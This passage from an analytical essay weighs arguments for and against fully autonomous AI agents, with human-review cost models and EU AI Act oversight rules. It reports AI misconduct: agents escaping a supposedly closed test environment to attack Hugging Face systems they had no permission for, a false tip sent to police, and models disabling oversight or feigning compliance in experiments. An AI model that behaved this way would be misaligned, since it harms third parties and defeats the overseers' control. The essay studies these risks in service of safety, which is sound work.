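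An owner can fix a rule about payments once somebody notices the gap. "Safe" is much harder to define for an agent that works on the open internet, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police illustrates. It would be easy to prove that an agent obeys a rule against submitting any form, but the agent would then be useless for much of its work. A rule against submitting false statements is closer to what people want, but whether the tip was true depended on events in Philadelphia, not on anything inside the program. Mirto and colleagues argue more generally that goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context, so developers can't state them as a fixed relation between input and output.

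*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a proof of safety with a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The guarantee is only as good as that description. For an agent controlling a chemical reactor, engineers may know the relevant physics well enough. For an agent that emails strangers, the model would have to predict how people respond, and an error in those predictions could make a valid proof worthless.

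Proof is therefore most useful for the software around an agent. A developer can prove that a payment program never exceeds its limit or that a sandbox never opens a network connection, provided the hardware and surrounding software behave as the proof assumes. These restrictions limit what an agent can do when its judgement fails, but the owner still needs a record of the agent's decisions to estimate how often its judgement fails within those limits.

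## Should fully autonomous agents be built?

The safety case for an invoice agent relies on its narrow job and payment limit. Most published arguments against full autonomy concern agents without such limits, which can write their own code or choose their own goals. Companies that have removed human approval mostly defend that choice for agents with automated checks. The two sides are therefore often discussing different systems, but they also disagree about how much safety a human supervisor adds.

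### The case against

Mitchell and colleagues, who wrote their paper at Hugging Face, base their case on the control that people give up. Their argument has four premises:

1. The language models inside current agents produce false and inconsistent output.
2. The more control a person hands to an agent, the more harm these faults can do.
3. An agent that can write and run its own code can get past limits that people have set.
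4. Semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of risk and benefit, and full autonomy has no clear benefit.

For the second premise, they reviewed product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and judged how autonomy affects 14 values. They concluded that risks to privacy, safety and security rise with autonomy, and that autonomy can increase both the risks and the benefits for efficiency and assistance. They did not measure accident rates, but the way errors accumulate over long tasks supports their judgement.

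The fourth premise is harder to defend, because an agent that finishes a job overnight does benefit its owner. Mitchell and colleagues would need to show that an agent with occasional human input provides nearly all of that benefit.

They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and found the error. This is good evidence for an independent check before a catastrophic, irreversible action. It is weaker evidence for having a person approve every file edit. The people in 1980 also had a second source of data, which someone approving an agent's actions often lacks.

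*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) gives twelve arguments for what it calls responsible human oversight. It defines a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives without such oversight. An agent that processes invoices toward a fixed goal doesn't meet this definition, however long it runs alone.

Their central argument is that an AI system could replace the goal its developers gave it with a harmful one, and that developers might not notice because models can hide their reasoning or pretend to comply. They cite experiments in which models tried to disable oversight after researchers strongly pushed them to pursue a goal. These experiments show that models can do this, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

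Adewumi and colleagues also warn that people trust AI output too readily and that a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually drove its answer. A human overseer would face both problems, so these arguments count against their remedy as well. They leave each developer to decide what responsible oversight involves, so their proposal could permit anything from approving every action to reading a weekly log.

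They also cite figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI incidents reported by the news media stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose to more than 600 after February 2023. But the rise followed the launch of ChatGPT, so it may reflect wider use and closer press attention. Without knowing how many systems were in use, nobody can tell from these figures whether individual systems became more dangerous.

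### An AI that answers questions but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building powerful AI that is not an agent. They argue that a highly capable system becomes uncontrollable only if it also has goals to pursue, and that current training methods can produce unwanted goals such as self-preservation. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions without trying to change anything.

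The design combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, with an inference system, which answers questions by weighting those theories by their probability. Suppose an agent wants to delete a database that is probably a spare copy, but there is a 5% chance that an online shop depends on it. If losing it would cost $100,000, the expected loss is $5,000. A system that considered only the most likely explanation would put the loss at zero.

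Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other agents. It would estimate the probability that an action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. With a limit of 1%, the software would block the deletion.

The main difficulty with a system that only answers questions is that a harness can turn its answers into actions. A user could ask which command is most likely to free up disk space, run that command automatically and repeat. Developers would therefore need to control both the system's training and its use. Such a system also leaves the work to someone else, and companies want agents mainly to do that work.

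### Human-agent teams first

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, argue that developers should concentrate on systems in which people and agents work together. A person can explain an ambiguous request, correct invented information and take over when the stakes are high. They express the value of an agent system as

U = V·S − Cₕ − Cₑ,

where V is the value of a successful task, S the success rate, Cₕ the cost of human involvement and Cₑ the cost of errors. The best amount of human involvement is whatever makes U largest.

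Suppose a task is worth $20. An agent working alone succeeds in 95% of tasks and makes a harmful mistake in 1%. With a reviewer, whose time costs $5 per task, it succeeds in 98% and makes a harmful mistake in 0.4%.

| Cost of a harmful mistake | Value per task, agent alone | Value per task, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $18.00 | $14.20 |
| $2,000 | −$1.00 | $6.60 |
| $10,000 | −$81.00 | −$25.40 |

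The reviewer is worth paying for once a mistake costs more than about $730. If a mistake costs $10,000, the owner shouldn't use the agent for this task even with a reviewer. The result depends heavily on the reviewer's attention. This reviewer prevents 60% of harmful mistakes, but one who prevented only 14%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, would be worth paying for only if a mistake cost more than about $3,100.

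Zou and colleagues accept that the best level of human involvement will fall as AI improves, so their disagreement with supporters of autonomy is mainly about timing. Adewumi and colleagues reject any time limit on their position.

The evidence for teams also has gaps. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations rarely measure the burden on the people involved, and that many studies use language models to simulate the human. They rightly argue that involving a person makes responsibility clearer. But a person who approves hundreds of actions a day can be legally responsible for a mistake they had little chance of noticing.

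Feng and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treat autonomy as a choice developers can make for each use. They recommend keeping the user in charge where mistakes have serious consequences, the work needs expertise, or the user wants to learn a skill. For work with many low-stakes decisions, they suggest an agent that asks the user only for approval. They think the risks of an L5 agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases, with two exceptions.

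The first is work where human intervention makes the result worse, perhaps because the information is too complex for the user to follow. For example, a person who overrules a strong chess program will usually choose a worse move. The second is a closed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world. OpenAI believed its hacking tests ran in such an environment until its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a developer who relies on isolation has to keep checking it.

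### The case for leaving the human out

The best practical case for removing human approval comes from companies that have done it. Anthropic defends auto mode by arguing that people stop reading approval requests carefully, and in its experiment the software blocked dangerous commands far more often than the human testers did. If that result carries over to real work, an agent with automated checks and limited permissions is safer than one whose requests are approved by someone who no longer reads them carefully. OpenAI built Auto-review for the same purpose.

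Both companies sell agents and benefit when customers use them more. They defend only partial autonomy, since both advise human review of high-stakes actions.

Opponents can reply that a tired approver is the wrong comparison. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved far fewer bad requests when the approval screen gave them more information. An owner could also limit approval requests to a few a day, for the most important actions. Auto mode also handled vague requests badly, and the person who made a request is better able to judge what it meant. The companies' argument is therefore strongest for commands that are dangerous whatever the owner intended.

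Speed is another reason to let agents act without human review. An agent defending a computer network may have only seconds to respond to an attack. Disconnecting a computer is also easier to authorise in advance than most actions, because it is narrow and reversible. OpenAI's system for halting its models lets a monitor act without waiting for a person. Zou and colleagues concede that human review is unsuitable for some time-critical uses, but argue that a short delay is acceptable in most complex work if it prevents serious errors.

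A few academics defend full autonomy in a stronger sense. Adewumi and colleagues identify three:

- Liu and colleagues (2023) want AI systems to keep learning and adapting by themselves after deployment. Engineers can't foresee every situation, so a system that has to wait for them will fail when it meets something new. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptation itself may be unsafe.
- Riesen (2022) makes a moral case for autonomous weapons that can "reliably adhere to the laws of war", partly because they would spare soldiers psychological harm as well as physical danger. Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen doesn't explain how anyone would verify that reliability.
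- Hooker and Kim (2019) argue, following the philosopher Immanuel Kant, that a truly autonomous machine must be ethical, because autonomy means acting on universal moral principles and not on desires.

Adewumi and colleagues answer Hooker and Kim by pointing out that humans are autonomous and often behave unethically. Hooker and Kim could reply that people who behave unethically are not acting autonomously in Kant's sense. But their argument would then have little bearing on language-model agents, which can run for days unsupervised without being autonomous in that sense.

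### Does the risk come from autonomy or from permissions?

Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs constantly without supervision but can use only a calculator. It is highly autonomous and almost harmless. Mitchell and colleagues warn about an agent that could drain its user's bank account, but that risk comes mostly from the agent's access to the account.

Suppose an agent pays 100 invoices a week and gets 0.2% of them wrong, losing the maximum payment each time. With a payment limit of $500 and no supervisor, it loses an average of $100 a week. A reviewer who catches 40% of the mistakes reduces this to $60. With a limit of $50,000 and the same reviewer, the agent loses an average of $6,000 a week, 60 times as much as the unsupervised agent with the $500 limit.

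Mitchell and colleagues are right that risk rises with autonomy if everything else stays the same and the supervisor catches at least some mistakes. But agents also differ in their permissions and in the stakes of their tasks, and these differences can affect risk far more than autonomy does. An owner who wants to reduce risk should usually restrict what the agent can do before paying someone to supervise it.

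In practice, though, greater autonomy often requires broader permissions. An L4 agent can ask its user for a password when it needs one. An L5 agent has nobody to ask, so its owner has to provide in advance every password it might need. The agent can then misuse any of them, and so can an attacker who takes control of it.

Permissions are also less dependable when an agent can write its own code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached systems they had no permission to use. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' third premise, and it is the best reason to treat a general-purpose coding agent differently from an invoice agent with a few fixed tools.

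### Does safety research speed up deployment?

Making agents safer can encourage people to use them where they would previously have kept a human involved. Anthropic developed auto mode to make unattended work safer, then made it the default on several plans. If doubts about reliability are holding back adoption, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests, successful safety research will lead to more unsupervised agents.

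Total harm is the number of runs multiplied by the average harm per run. Suppose research reduces serious failures from 1 in 1,000 runs to 1 in 5,000, while use grows from one million runs to ten million. Serious failures would still double, from 1,000 to 2,000. Whether this is a bad outcome also depends on the useful work done in the extra nine million runs and the mistakes people would have made doing that work themselves.

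The effect of safety research on autonomous agents depends on what users would have done without it. Some Claude Code users already skip every permission prompt, and giving them an automated check makes them safer without removing a supervisor. A hospital waiting for better evidence might respond to the same research by letting agents work alone for the first time. Nobody appears to have measured how many users are in each position.

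Companies have released many agents while publishing little about their safety. Holding back research would therefore probably not stop deployment, and would leave owners knowing less about the agents they already use.

Some research can slow deployment by finding a serious fault, which gives a developer a reason to delay a release until a method is found to fix it. Developers could reduce the conflict by deciding before a study what result would justify removing human approval.

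People who oppose building fully autonomous agents can still want more research on them. Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous agents, which need many of the same protections as fully autonomous ones. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, Margaret Mitchell says innovation is most needed in guardrails, security and privacy.

### What the law requires

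The European Union's AI Act mainly addresses unsupervised agents through a duty of human oversight, which covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk. It doesn't ban agents for running without a supervisor. The oversight duty has not yet taken effect. The EU postponed it in July 2026 because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

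| Type of system | Examples | Oversight duty applies from |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | Recruitment, credit checks, critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems that are not high-risk | Most invoice payment and file editing | Does not apply |

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy.

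Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so it may be enough for someone to watch the system and be able to stop it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control. A high-risk agent that ran overnight with nobody watching would be hard to reconcile with the general duty of human oversight.

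The Commission may limit the duty for some regulated products where other EU law gives at least equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify which products, according to the amending law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent sold for general office work could count as high-risk if its provider markets it for a broad range of uses without consistently excluding the high-risk ones. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. A customer who turns an ordinary agent into a recruitment system can also take on the provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

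Adding a human doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft. A company also can't avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk task among several agents, because the draft treats linked agents with a high-risk purpose as one system. If the shop agent Luna interviewed job applicants in the EU, it would probably fall under the recruitment category even if a manager made the final choice.

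The duty may not cover older systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Agents often receive new models and tools, so whether an older agent is covered will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

Meeting the duty also won't guarantee good supervision. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A speaker quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." The experiments on human approval support that warning.

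The AI Act does ban practices including social scoring, harmful manipulation and, since 2 December 2026, systems that create sexual deepfakes without consent. None of these bans depends on whether a human is supervising. But a separate EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. An agent that rejects loan applications by itself could breach that rule, while one that organises its owner's files would not.
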